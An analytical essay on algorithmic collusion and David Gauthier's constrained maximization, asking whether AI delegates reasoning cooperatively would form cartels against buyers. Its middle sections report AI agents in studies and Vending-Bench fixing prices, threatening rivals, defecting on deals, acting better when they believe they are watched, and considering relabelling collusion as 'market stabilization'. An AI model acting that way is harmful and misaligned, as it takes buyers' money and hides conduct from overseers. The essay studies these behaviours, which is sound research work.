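If B makes 40 on the first day, it earns 1,600. On the second day it earns at most 1,600 if A hasn't changed its algorithm and at most 2,000 if A has. If m is the probability that A has changed it, B's two-day total averages at most 3,200 + 400m. If B instead makes 30 on the first day and 40 on the second, it earns 1,500 on the first day. On the second day it earns 2,000 if A hasn't changed its algorithm and at least 1,600 if A has, so its total averages at least 3,500 − 400m. Making 30 on the first day is therefore better for B whenever m is below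 three eighths.

So B holds back on the first day even though A is making 40, because it can count on A's algorithm to hold back in return. If A's algorithm stays in place, each seller earns 3,500 over the two days, compared with 3,200 if both had made 40 throughout. A got B to cooperate just by installing an algorithm that B could read.

In Salcedo's full model, customers and firms' chances to revise their algorithms arrive at random. If customers come often and revisions are rare, then in every equilibrium, joint profits are very likely to stay close to a monopolist's once each firm has had a chance to revise. The argument depends on rivals being able to decode an algorithm, and on the algorithm staying unchanged long enough to make decoding worthwhile.

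The need for rare revisions is a weakness of Salcedo's main result, which is for the limiting case where sellers give almost no weight to what happens after the next revision. In *Supplemental Appendix to Pricing with algorithms*, Lamba and Zhuk (2026) calculate that, at an interest rate of 5 percent a year, even a weight of 0.5 would mean that each seller revises its algorithm about once in 20 years, and a weight of 0.1 about once in 180 years. At the same interest rate, a seller that revises five times a year gives the future a weight of about 0.99.

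Lamba and Zhuk find that when sellers revise their algorithms frequently, monopoly pricing is no longer inevitable if a seller's choice of algorithm can depend on the whole history of earlier choices. Many outcomes are then possible, including competitive ones, but some depend on bizarre strategies. In one example, the sellers choose the rule "always charge the low price" thirteen times in a row before switching. Lamba and Zhuk think it more realistic to assume that each seller responds only to the rival's current algorithm, which economists call a Markov perfect equilibrium. Under that assumption, some collusion is inevitable however often the sellers revise. Neither seller earns less than it would under competition, and at least one eventually earns about as much as it would if both charged the monopoly price, or more.

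The 2022 version of the paper explains why low prices don't last. Suppose that A's algorithm always charges the low price. B can respond with an algorithm that matches A's price. B loses nothing by this, because both prices stay low for now. When A can next revise its algorithm, it sees that B would match a high price too, so its best response is to install a matching algorithm that starts high. B also gains from the higher price, so matching was a better choice for B than always charging the low price.

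A seller that cares little about the future will cheat on a cartel held together by threats. But in the two-price version of Lamba and Zhuk's model, sellers that give little enough weight to what happens after the next revision always end up at the monopoly price. This is because each seller is responding to an algorithm already in place, and the best response to an algorithm that matches prices is to charge a high price.

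"Inevitable" is a strong word for a result that depends so much on how one models the sellers' choices. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026) examines a market with two sellers, nine possible prices and 67,068 possible pricing algorithms. It looks for pairs of algorithms where neither seller would gain by switching on its own, which is a less demanding test of stability than Lamba and Zhuk's. In 156,025 such pairs, both sellers always charge the lowest price, and in 627 they both charge the same higher price. Low prices can therefore be stable even when sellers use algorithms, but the counts don't show which outcome is more likely, since a single high-price pair might be much easier for sellers to find.

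### The buyers are in none of the formulas

None of the three conditions for cooperation depends on the buyers' losses. Gauthier's condition contains three probabilities and the sellers' payoffs, the patience condition contains only the sellers' profits, and Tennenholtz's theorem contains only the payoffs of the players who submit programs. If the cartel cost the buyers 14,000 instead of 1,400 and the sellers' profits stayed the same, p would still have to be 2.5 times q when half the delegates are constrained, and d would still have to be at least one half. Two bakers deciding whether to share a van would face the same thresholds if their payoffs matched the sellers'.

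The traits that make a delegate a good partner therefore also make it a good cartel member. It can tell which other delegates will cooperate, they can tell whether it will, and it keeps its agreements. Critch and colleagues consider it desirable that no opponent can exploit DUPOC and that DUPOC rewards others for cooperating in an easily verified way. These properties are desirable for the bakers, but they are just as useful for fixing prices.

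A programmer could write a delegate that makes 30 only if the rival will too and the buyers won't be worse off. Its code could be as readable as DUPOC's. In the sellers' market, though, it would always make 40 and earn its principal 1,600 instead of 1,800, so a firm would need a reason besides profit to install it.

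## What AI agents have done when put in charge of prices and bids

Most agents in pricing experiments can't read each other's code. They see past prices and, in some experiments, messages from their rivals, but many have still kept prices high. It is less clear whether they did so as constrained maximizers, as patient straight maximizers, or out of habit. The answer matters to buyers because it affects how long a cartel lasts once a member could gain by cheating.

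### Programs that learned by trial and error

Most later experiments build on one that Emilio Calvano and three co-authors published in 2020. They used Q-learning, in which a program tries out prices, records the resulting profits, and gradually comes to favor the most profitable ones. Two such programs sold similar but not identical products, so a seller that charged slightly more than its rival lost only some of its customers. The competitive price here is the one at which neither seller can raise its current profit by changing its own price alone.

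The programs could not communicate and were not told to cooperate, yet they settled on prices above the competitive level. Lee (2026) recounts in *Who Leads and Who Collects* that they also learned to punish a price cut and then return to the high price. Lee also cites researchers who doubt that such results always reflect strategy, since a program that stops exploring too early may never discover that a lower price would earn more.

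According to *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), firms might avoid these programs because they are slow and expensive to train and easy for competitors to exploit. Neither problem applies in the same way to a language model, which a firm can use from the first day.

### Language models with a profit goal

Fish and colleagues had GPT-4 agents set prices for both firms in Calvano's market, in runs of 300 periods. Each agent saw up to 100 periods of both firms' prices and its own sales and profits, and it could leave notes for itself for the next period. The researchers told each agent to seek the highest long-run profit, but didn't mention cooperation or retaliation, or that the rival was also an AI.

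The experiment used two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One version warned the agent not to do anything that would undermine profitability. The other reminded it that a seller usually sells more by pricing below its competitor. The competitive price was $1.47, and a monopolist owning both firms would have charged $1.92. Agents with the reminder about undercutting charged $1.69 on average. Agents with the profitability warning charged more, sometimes above the monopoly price, and earned close to monopoly profits. A firm could easily choose the more harmful wording without realizing that it affected prices.

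The August 2026 version of the paper adds 21 runs with GPT-5.2, a much newer model, using the warning about profitability. The average price in these runs was $1.79. If both sellers charged that price, buyers would lose about $28 per period compared with the competitive price, according to the standard formula for consumer surplus in this kind of market. The sellers would gain about $20 between them, and the rest would be deadweight loss.

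Fish and colleagues also looked into why prices were high. They restarted their GPT-4 runs from an early period, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose again. Its price rose by about 4 cents on average. Notes about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. So the agents' notes affected their prices, although only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in their plans mentioned price wars.

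The same approach worked in auctions. Two agents bid repeatedly for an item worth the same to both, with the higher bidder winning and paying its own bid. Competition should push the bids up to about the item's full value. When told that lower bids mean higher profits, each agent averaged earnings of 11.5 percent of the item's value per auction, so the auctioneer lost 23 percent. When told that higher bids win more often, each earned 0.6 percent. There were only 12 runs of each kind.

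### Does anyone punish a cheat?

High prices alone don't show that sellers are enforcing them. Fish and colleagues found that their agents tended to follow each other's price changes, as one would expect if each agent rewarded high prices and punished low ones. But Tran and Yu (2026) point out in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* that prices also move together when each seller only maximizes its current profit.

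Tran and Yu therefore tested for punishment. They saved a market partway through, copied it, and forced one agent in the copy to cut its price for one period. Both versions used the same random draws, so differences in the rival's later prices came almost entirely from the cut. A seller interested only in current profit would lower its own price by 29 to 44 percent of the cut, depending on the circumstances, so only a larger response counts as punishment.

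Q-learning programs punished a price cut with one 1.3 times as large, and the seller that cut first lost money by it. Only one of nine language-model agents with instructions but no special training punished cuts, and most of the agents that wrote about price wars never waged one. The agent that did punish, GPT-5.2 in Fish and colleagues' setup, matched cuts in full, but only two of its eight sessions had looked like a cartel to begin with.

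Training can produce agents that punish price cuts, but this depends on the training partner. Tran and Yu trained a very small language model in the same market. When it practiced against copies of itself, it learned to charge a fixed markup and ignore its rival. Against a partner that copied its last price, it learned to charge the monopoly price but not to punish price cuts. Against a partner that kept undercutting it, it learned to match price cuts, and in four of nine training runs the matching made a 10 percent cut unprofitable.

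Pairs of agents trained in either of the last two ways could earn the same cartel profits, and someone looking only at prices could not have told them apart. But if a new seller undercut them, only the agents that match price cuts would respond. The models were tiny by current standards, so a larger model trained with the same partners might learn something else.

### More sellers, impatient sellers and mixed models

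Collusion may be harder in real markets, where competing agents are not always identical. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested this with a DeepSeek model in the same market, using ten runs of up to 1,000 periods for each arrangement. Patient agents were instructed to give next period's profit 95 percent of the weight of this period's, while impatient agents gave future profits no weight. Two patient agents settled at $1.80, 22 percent above the competitive price of $1.47. Two impatient agents charged the competitive price, and a patient agent facing an impatient one settled at $1.62.

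Prices also fell, to $1.58, when one of two patient agents couldn't see the other's past prices, as one would expect if a cartel relies on detecting cheats. A language model paired with a Q-learning program never settled on a stable high price. Pairing a larger DeepSeek model with a smaller one barely changed the price, because one led and the other learned to follow.

Keppo and colleagues measure every price against $1.47, the competitive price with two sellers, even when there are more than two. Competition among more sellers should push prices lower than that, so the last two columns below compare prices with the competitive price for the actual number of sellers, calculated from the same demand formula.

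| Sellers | Price charged | Above the two-seller benchmark | Competitive price for this number | Above that price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | 22% | $1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | 36% | $1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | 11% | $1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | 3% | $1.31 | 15% |

By this measure, four sellers collude about as successfully as two, and three do much better, charging exactly what a monopolist owning all three firms would. The five sellers' prices never settled, and the figure reported for them is the lowest of their final prices, so their average was higher. Collusion weakens with more than three sellers, but the 3 percent figure makes the outcome look much closer to competition than it was.

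Collusion between GPT-5-mini agents, which the researchers ran five times per arrangement, was less fragile. Two patient agents charged $2.31. Pairing a patient agent with an impatient one lowered the price to $2.00, and giving the two agents unequal data lowered it to $2.09. Both prices are still above the $1.92 that a monopolist would charge, so buyers would have gained little from the reductions.

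Lee tested sellers that used different companies' models. Four sellers competed for 200 periods in each run, and Lee ran each combination of models 20 times. The models were the cheapest that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek offered, and they could not communicate. The collusion index in the table is 0 when the sellers earn the competitive profit and 1 when they earn the monopoly profit.

| Sellers | Average price | Collusion index | Consumer surplus |
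|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 1.33 | 0 | 1.02 |
| Monopoly benchmark | 2.05 | 1 | 0.36 |
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 0.86 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0.29 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

Claude and Gemini agents were evidently still able to collude when there were four sellers. The GPT agents earned less than they would have under competition, only because their prices had drifted so high that customers stopped buying. Those customers were worse off than they would have been under a monopoly, so an authority that looked only at profits would miss the problem.

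Mixing models helped buyers a great deal when all four models were present, but a group of two Gemini and two Claude agents harmed buyers slightly more than a monopolist would. The effects of particular pairings could be due to chance, since none remained statistically significant after Lee corrected for testing several mixtures at once. The drop in harm with the four-way mixture remained significant on one of two tests.

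Lee concludes that the tendency to collude is a property of the model, but it also seems to depend partly on how a firm connects the model to the market, which Lee held fixed. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied sellers of identical goods, where the cheapest seller gets all the customers and competition should drive the price down almost to cost. Agents that saw the full list of past prices and named a new price every period could keep prices high. Agents that instead saw a summary of past results and only occasionally updated the probabilities assigned to each price moved toward the competitive price.

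### Cartels by message

Agents that can communicate can agree on a high price without first raising their prices step by step. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes one simulation in which three agents raised their prices in steps until all of them charged 15 in the tenth turn, and another in which the agents used a communication channel to agree on 15 in the first turn. Agents have also coordinated in simulated auctions with a chat channel, and Tran and Yu cite a 2025 experiment by Agrawal and colleagues as an example.

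The most detailed examples come from Vending-Bench, a test by the AI safety company Andon Labs. The test gives an agent 500 dollars and a simulated year to run a vending machine, and scores it on its final bank balance. In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. Andon Labs, as quoted by Futurism, says this setting leads to price wars.

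In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 organized a price cartel. Its rivals ran on Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, according to Inc. The newsletter *claude formed a price cartel mmm 37* reports that Opus 4.6 recruited all three and proposed charging $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water.

Later Claude models continued to fix prices, though Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 did so less often than its predecessors. In one run, it agreed to a rival's proposal, then raised its main drink prices by about 34 percent. It later noted that the collusion had "held perfectly". It also frequently threatened agents that cut their prices, warning one that it would run out of money first in a price war.

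Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers five Arena runs in which Claude Fable 5 competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 ever proposed price fixing, which Opus 4.8 accepted and GPT-5.5 never did. In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. With samples this small, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in ten even if the two models were equally prone to collude. Part of the difference may also come from Fable 5 sending about six times as many emails. Despite its cartels, Fable 5 finished the Arena behind both rivals.

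In the July 2026 round, GPT-5.6 Sol competed against Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. All three bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. After the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes. Sol gave up one cent of a 65-cent margin to become the cheapest seller, in a simulation where customers nearly always choose the cheapest option.

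Sol finished that round first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi with about $3,200, according to TechFeed. One round isn't enough to tell whether the undercutting put Sol ahead. The agents knew their rivals were AIs, but human pseudonyms hid which model ran each machine, so they couldn't judge a rival by its model's reputation.

### Profit goals and simulated customers

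None of the main pricing experiments asked agents to weigh the buyers' interests. Fish and colleagues told their agents to make long-run profit the top priority, Lee's agents had a similar goal, and Vending-Bench scores only the final balance. The results show what a delegate may do when its principal asks it to make money and leaves everything else to its judgment. A careful firm would probably add instructions about the law, but a less careful one might give its agent instructions very close to the researchers'.

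The agents in Vending-Bench also often recognized that they were in a simulation. In one run, Opus 4.8 reasoned that the simulation allowed sellers to coordinate prices by message, and then did so. Fable 5 considered not paying money it owed because the customers were only "part of the simulation anyway". An agent that reasons like this might behave better with real customers, so the experiments may exaggerate the danger.

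But this can't be the whole explanation. Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to get it to, although the insurer was simulated too. It had also written that price fixing was unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", and later in the same run it considered presenting a price agreement as "market stabilization". Andon Labs speculates that the model is more likely to avoid misconduct that is easy to detect than misconduct that is seriously harmful. If so, it might also collude in a real market, and hide it better.

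Agents can also look more honest than they are because they know they are being tested. Opus 4.8 declined one proposal because colluding was "probably against the rules", and Andon Labs thought its good behavior came mainly from fear of the consequences. Such an agent might accept the same proposal if it thought nobody was watching.

### Filling stations and other real markets

The best-known field evidence comes from Germany, where Assad and colleagues (2024) studied filling stations that had adopted pricing software. According to Lee's summary of the study, in places with just two competing stations, margins (the gap between what a station charges and what it pays for fuel) rose after both adopted the software but not when only one did. This fits the idea that the programs had learned not to undercut each other. If the software had simply helped each station to price better, a single adopter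 should have gained too.

Lee also cites a study of Amazon in which automated pricing followed patterns consistent with tacit collusion. Fish and colleagues report that Adams and colleagues (2026) found markups grew faster at firms that had adopted AI pricing. This is weaker evidence of collusion, because a firm's markup can also rise when it predicts demand better or cuts its costs.

These studies provide little evidence about language models. Delta and Virgin Atlantic have recently adopted generative AI pricing tools, but Keppo and colleagues note that such uses are too new to have produced much public data. For now, we have to combine field evidence about older software with laboratory evidence about newer agents.

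### What kind of agents are these?

Sol proposed a joint strategy, waited for the others to accept, and defected when that was more profitable. Its behavior is the easiest to classify because an agent that only maximized its own profit would do the same.

None of the agents has clearly shown itself to be a constrained maximizer. Opus 4.8 kept at least one cartel going, but it also threatened price wars, and a patient straight maximizer would do the same while there were future sales to protect. Researchers could distinguish the two types by telling two agents that the next sale is their last, since only constrained maximizers would then have a reason to keep the price up. Lee told the agents that the game would last an unknown number of rounds, which gives both types a reason to cooperate.

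When DeepSeek agents undercut the Gemini agents by six cents in Lee's mixed market, the Gemini agents mostly let them. A constrained maximizer would have stopped keeping its prices high, so the Gemini agents looked more like unconditional cooperators. They still benefited from the collusion, though less than the DeepSeek agents did, with a collusion index of 0.59 against 0.87. Buyers gained little from the undercutting because prices stayed far above the competitive level.

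Disloyalty helps buyers mainly when it breaks the cartel. A one-cent undercut like Sol's saves them almost nothing by itself, but it can save them a lot if the betrayed sellers start to compete.

Making agents more trustworthy could therefore hurt buyers. Andon Labs, which treats lying and price fixing as two kinds of misconduct, found that Opus 4.8 had stopped lying but still fixed prices, though less often. Buyers gain from such a change only if the number of cartels falls faster than the rate at which they collapse. If a broken agreement means a return to competition, agents that always agree to collude but immediately break half their agreements do as much harm as agents that agree half the time and always keep their word.

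A reliable agent doesn't threaten buyers if it refuses to join a cartel. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, refused to collude in Vending-Bench, writing that ethics and integrity mattered more than short-term gains.

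## Does constrained maximization recommend joining a cartel?

A delegate that turns down a cartel needs a reason to do so. For a constrained maximizer built strictly on Gauthier's lines, the reason would have to come from his theory, and at first sight his theory supports joining. One can set out the argument in five steps:

1. When people who each maximize for themselves end up worse off than they could be by acting jointly, rational agents hold back and keep to a joint strategy.
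2. Rival sellers are in that position.
3. So rational sellers who can read one another well enough form a cartel and keep to it.
4. Morality is the constraint that rational agents accept on the pursuit of their own interests.
5. So morality requires the sellers to keep to the cartel.

Hardly anyone would accept the conclusion, and Gauthier probably wouldn't have either. But he can't avoid it just by adding that price fixing is immoral. If the first three steps are sound and joining the cartel is immoral, then rational agents have good reason to act immorally, which is what he set out to disprove.

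### Whose dilemma is it?

The opening step is central to Gauthier's theory, and he later held a stronger version of it. *Morals by Agreement* argues that people have reason to become constrained maximizers because they can expect to do better that way. Hurley, in *Rational Deliberation*, a review of Gauthier's selected papers, says that Gauthier later rejected the maximizing theory of rationality altogether. On his later view, staying silent is the rational choice for the two prisoners in its own right, not because it follows from a disposition they had reason to choose. Making 30 units would then be the rational choice for the two sellers.

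Gauthier objected that, under the standard theory, a fully rational interaction could fail to produce benefits that some people might have enjoyed "at no cost to others". The sellers' extra 400 fits that description only if "others" means the other seller, because it costs the buyers 1,400.

The same ambiguity runs through Gauthier's 1983 lectures. He defines Pareto-optimality in terms of what any person would gain or lose, so the definition covers buyers. He adds that an outcome has a separate value for each actor, "or indeed for each person affected by it". In the book, he likewise calls an outcome sub-optimal when at least one alternative "would benefit everyone". Yet when he applies the definition to his two prisoners, he compares only their sentences and concludes that a double confession is not optimal. If he had counted the prosecutor, who prefers two confessions to none, the double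 confession would have been optimal.

Gauthier has some basis for leaving the buyers out. In the lectures, he distinguishes parametric choice, where a person treats the circumstances as fixed, from strategic choice, where the circumstances include other people who adjust to what that person does. He ties moral principles to strategic choice. The two sellers choose strategically, but each buyer sees a price and decides whether to pay it. The buyers are therefore not players in the sellers' game, though they have a lot at stake in it. Whether the sellers face a dilemma that calls for constraint depends on whether optimality is judged by the outcomes for the players alone or for everyone affected.

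### Two accounts of when morality arises

Gauthier gave two accounts of when people need morality, and they have different implications for the sellers. Under one, which might be called the equilibrium account, people need morality when an equilibrium isn't optimal. An equilibrium is an outcome in which everyone's behavior is a best response to everyone else's. In *No Need for Morality* (1982), Gauthier wrote that moral constraints arise "only in the gap" between equilibrium and optimum. If there is no gap, nobody can gain from a constraint except at someone else's expense.

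Gauthier (1986) calls the perfectly competitive market a "morally free zone" and suggests that we think of morality as arising from market failure. In a perfect market, people own what they bring to trade and take no interest in their trading partners' interests. Each unit of a good benefits only the person who consumes it, no activity has side effects on people who haven't chosen to be party to it, and no individual can affect prices. Economists have proved that the equilibrium of such a market is optimal. In the 1982 essay, Gauthier calls morality a "Visible Foot", which people need only where Adam Smith's Invisible Hand fails to turn the pursuit of gain to mutual benefit.

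The two accounts agree about many of Gauthier's examples. A factory that pollutes the air harms people without their agreement, so the market has failed. If many factory owners pollute and all of them breathe the air, they may also be stuck in an equilibrium that is worse for each of them than clean air.

The two accounts conflict when sellers form a cartel. Suppose the market from the earlier example has sixty sellers instead of two, and each makes two units that cost 20 apiece. With 120 units on the market, the price is 20 and nobody makes a profit. (Any one seller could move the price by a dollar or so, but effects that small are left out of the theory of perfect competition.) If all sixty halved their output, the price would rise to 80 and each would earn 60. A seller that kept making two units while the others made one would earn 118, so the sellers need constraint to keep the price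 up.

If the equilibrium account is applied to the sellers, they are in the gap where morality belongs, and a cartel is the constraint that closes it. According to the market-failure account, however, the market is working perfectly, and the cartel would make it fail, reducing total value from 7,200 to 5,400.

With only two sellers, the accounts have opposite implications. The market already falls short of the ideal, because the price is 60 and the cost is 20. If morality is meant to repair market failures, the sellers should each make more than 40 units, but to solve their own dilemma they would each make 30. Gauthier didn't draw either conclusion. He warned in the 1982 essay that, without a good theory of imperfect markets, he had to "remain at the level of the ideal". This seriously limits how well his view applies to firms, since few of them sell in anything like a perfect market.

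Gauthier continued to use both ideas. *Achieving Pareto-Optimality* (Gauthier, 2013) describes a social contract as coordinating people's choices to reach an optimum "when the Invisible Hand is absent". The Invisible Hand is present for the sixty sellers, and it causes their trouble.

### Rent and control over prices

Gauthier's 1982 essay never mentions monopolies or cartels. It comes closest when it discusses economic rent, which is what someone earns beyond the amount needed to get them to supply a good or service. Gauthier's example is the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, who sold out arenas that were usually half full. His salary therefore included a large payment for talents that nobody else could offer. Gauthier was inclined to think that rent needed no moral assessment either, but he left the question as "unfinished business". He added that anyone who thinks markets need morality would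 have to base their case on rent.

Gauthier was more cautious in the book. A blog post, *Morals by Agreement, Perfect Competition, Perfect Monopoly*, quotes him as writing that his argument for a morally free zone "has not been shown to apply" to the parts of transactions that involve rent. He planned to return to the subject when considering a perfectly competitive market as something rational people would agree to establish.

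A cartel's profit resembles rent, since at a price of 80 each unit brings in 60 more than it costs to make. But unlike Gretzky, who didn't cause his talents to be scarce, the two sellers create scarcity by leaving 20 units unmade, much as if the best players in the league had agreed to sit out half the season to raise their salaries. If Gretzky's rent is open to moral assessment, the cartel's profit surely is too.

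The essay also contains a condition that excludes cartels, though Gauthier didn't use it that way. In a perfect market, no individual can "control the terms of interaction for others". Two sellers who agree on output gain much of that control. Gauthier allows that morality would have a role if a group reached an optimal outcome by compelling other people. Charging 80 for something that costs 20 is less clearly compulsion, because the buyers don't have to buy it.

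### Competition as cooperation

In *Risks and Wrongs* (1992), the legal philosopher Jules Coleman rejected the idea that cooperation is justified only where competition fails. Walt's *The Relation Between Competition and Cooperation* sets out Coleman's reasons and disputes them.

Coleman argues that competition is a failure to cooperate. All producers would like to sell above cost, but each has reason to undercut the rest. Prices stay competitive because producers can't sustain an agreement to fix them. Gauthier wrote in the book that the structure of the perfect market is "the very antithesis of the Prisoner's Dilemma". He is right about buyers and sellers taken together, but the sellers alone face a Prisoner's Dilemma, and the market's good results depend on their failing to cooperate with each other.

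Coleman also argues that competition depends on earlier cooperation, because people can't trade unless they cooperate in respecting one another's property and refraining from force and fraud. This suggests an objection to the cartel. Buyers already cooperate with sellers by paying for goods instead of stealing them, so fixing prices could be a defection from that larger arrangement as well as cooperation within a smaller one.

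Walt objects that a perfect market requires only that nobody steals or cheats, which could happen without an agreement to prohibit it, for example if nobody wanted to steal or theft were technically impossible. He concedes that these are only logical possibilities and that actual markets need enforced prohibitions, so his objection does little to defend a cartel in an actual market.

The more serious difficulty is that Coleman relies on too few rules. A cartel that openly announces its price doesn't steal, threaten or deceive, so price fixing would be a defection only if the earlier agreement included a rule against it. The blogger raises a parallel point about concern for others, which Gauthier excludes from the perfect market. If such concern would disrupt the market, isn't the need to hold it back a moral constraint by Gauthier's own standard? One can say the same of the need to refrain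 from collusion, which would then belong to what Gauthier calls the market's "underlying, antecedent morality". But he would still have to show that rational people have reason to accept it.

### Counting everyone affected

Gauthier's most natural reply to the five-step argument is that optimality must account for everyone affected. If the buyers count, the two sellers face no dilemma, because their equilibrium of 40 units each is already optimal. Rational agents then have no constraint to accept, and the argument fails at its second step.

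This reply removes a reason for forming the cartel but doesn't give a reason against it. If the buyers count, the outcome in which the sellers make 30 each is also Pareto-optimal, since every other combination of outputs lowers at least one seller's profit. All four outcomes in the sellers' table are optimal. Pareto-optimality doesn't rule out benefiting one person at another's expense. A straight maximizer would take any opportunity it noticed to move from one optimal outcome to another that paid it more.

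### Fair shares among the members

Gauthier has a second defense, which is that his theory doesn't recommend joining every venture that benefits its members. Gauthier (1986) defines justice as requiring people to act, when they can, on a joint strategy that is both optimal and fair. *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice* (Koons 1994) explains the disposition behind this requirement, which is narrow compliance. A narrowly compliant agent takes part in a cooperative scheme only if it gets at least a fair share of the benefits. A broadly compliant agent is also trustworthy, but will accept less than a fair share.

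Gauthier's measure of fairness is called minimax relative concession. Each party begins by claiming the most it could get without driving the others away. Its relative concession is the amount of this claim that it gives up, divided by the whole gain it claimed:

relative concession = (claim − what the party gets) / (claim − what it would get without a deal).

The fair agreement is the one that makes the largest concession as small as possible.

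Each seller earns 1,600 without a deal. A can claim at most about 1,933, which it would earn if B always made 30 units and A made 40 two-thirds of the time. B would then earn 1,600, the same as without a deal, so it would reject any larger claim. B can claim the same amount with the roles reversed.

| Agreement | A earns | B earns | A's concession | B's concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both always make 30 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 40% | 40% |
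| B makes 30, A makes 40 half the time | 1,900 | 1,650 | 10% | 85% |

No agreement brings the larger concession below 40 percent, so the equal cartel is the fair one. A narrowly compliant delegate acting for B would turn down the lopsided deal and accept the equal one.

The buyers don't appear in this calculation because it divides a venture's gains among the people who must agree to it. The sellers need the buyers' money, but not their agreement to the cut in output. The buyers therefore have no claim from which to make a concession, and the equal cartel would pass the test however much it cost them.

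Narrow compliance also protects outsiders poorly because it works through refusal. If everyone is narrowly compliant, nobody can get more than a fair share from their partners, since the partners would refuse to cooperate. But a cartel's members don't ask buyers to join, so buyers have no chance to refuse.

Buyers can refuse to buy, however, and a narrowly compliant buyer might treat each purchase as a small joint venture. Someone who values a unit at 100 could refuse to pay 80 for it because the seller would get 60 of the 80 in value that the trade creates. But that buyer would lose a gain of 20 by refusing, and the same principle would rule out many ordinary purchases. At the old price of 60, someone who valued a unit at 70 gained only 10, while the seller gained 40.

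### Does rationality widen the group?

Gauthier wants to derive morality from "the non-moral premises of rational choice", as Moore quotes him in *Gauthier's Contractarian Morality*. Stipulating that a venture must be fair to everyone it affects would conflict with that aim. If delegates must consider the buyers because ignoring them would be unfair, the derivation already assumes a moral premise.

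A game in the 1983 lectures suggests how rationality alone might rule out joining a cartel. Three players each show heads or tails without communicating. If all three show heads, each wins a dollar, and this is the game's only equilibrium. But if A and B expect C to show heads, they can both show tails and win $1.50 each by taking C's dollar and splitting it. Gauthier thinks a consistent principle must recommend the same choices in the whole game and in the part that remains when we take some players' choices as given. So it can't recommend heads to everyone and then, given that C will show heads, recommend tails to A and B.

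A principle of cooperating for mutual benefit seems to fail this test in the sellers' market. Applied to the sellers and buyers together, the principle gives no reason to depart from 40 units each. But if the sellers assume the buyers will pay whatever price results, and apply it only to themselves, it favors 30 units each. This objection doesn't appeal to fairness, so it is the kind of argument Gauthier needs.

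However, a delegate can restore consistency either by always considering everyone affected or by considering only the other parties to the deal. Gauthier used the game to criticize egoism, not to decide whose interests count, and he cautioned against drawing too firm a conclusion from it.

Joint reasoning doesn't settle whether to join a cartel either. Sugden's *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation* interprets constrained maximization as a version of team reasoning, in which the players ask what "we" should do. In one of his examples, two footballers must each choose left or right at the same moment. They have a 10 percent chance of scoring if both go left, an 11 percent chance if both go right, and no chance otherwise. They should obviously both go right, but neither can work this out by asking only what is best given the other's choice. They have no reason to consider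 the goalkeeper's interests, and two sellers can reason as a team in the same way. But unlike the goalkeeper, who agreed to play a game in which the other side tries to score, the buyers haven't agreed to let the sellers fix prices.

Gauthier's best reply is therefore to dispute the fourth step, that morality is the constraint rational agents accept. In the lectures, he says that such a constraint is necessary for morality but not sufficient. A moral principle must also be acceptable to everyone, so it must leave each person better off than general egoism would. The sellers' agreement, taken by itself, leaves the buyers with 1,800 instead of 3,200, so it isn't a moral principle even though two rational agents accept it. It therefore doesn't follow that morality requires the agreement.

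The third step still stands, because a delegate could accept that the cartel has nothing to do with morality and join it anyway. To rule this out, Gauthier would have to show both that rational people would all agree to forbid cartels and that the sellers would be rational to comply. Each seller keeps its agreement with the other partly because breaking it would lead the other to make 40 units. The buyers can retaliate mainly by buying less, and the cartel's profits already reflect that.

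Suppose, though, that Gauthier is right about this and the sellers have to bargain with the buyers, who share a single delegate. The best plan for all three is to make 120 units, sell them at cost, and have the buyers pay each seller a fixed fee. This raises the total value from 6,400 to 7,200, a gain of 800. Each of the three could claim the whole gain, so minimax relative concession gives each of them a third. Each seller ends up with about 1,867, which is more than it would earn in the cartel, and the buyers end up with about 3,467.

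But the sellers could do better still by forming their cartel before bargaining with the buyers. Each seller, and the buyers as a group, would then start with 1,800. Dividing the further gain of 1,800 equally would leave each party with 2,400. That agreement is optimal for everyone affected and fair by Gauthier's measure, yet it leaves the buyers with 800 less than they had when the sellers competed. Including the buyers in the bargain therefore protects them only if something prevents the sellers from using the cartel as their starting point. In Gauthier's theory, the Lockean proviso serves this purpose.

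## Does a cartel make its buyers worse off in Gauthier's sense?

Whether the proviso can stop the sellers from using their cartel as a starting point depends on what counts as making someone worse off. The proviso goes back to John Locke, who thought that people could take land and goods from the common stock if they left "enough, and as good" for others. Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, kept the underlying thought that acquiring something should not worsen the position of people who can no longer use it. Gauthier adopted Nozick's interpretation and used it to rule out taking advantage of anyone before the bargaining begins.

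### The proviso and its test

Lehning (1990), in *Right constraints?*, quotes Gauthier's central formulation, which prohibits "bettering one's situation through interaction that worsens the situation of another" unless one would otherwise have to worsen one's own situation.

Gauthier judges whether A worsens B's situation by asking how B would have fared in A's absence, and whether A gains through interaction with B by asking how A would have fared in B's absence. A violates the proviso only if B would have done better without A and A would have done worse without B.

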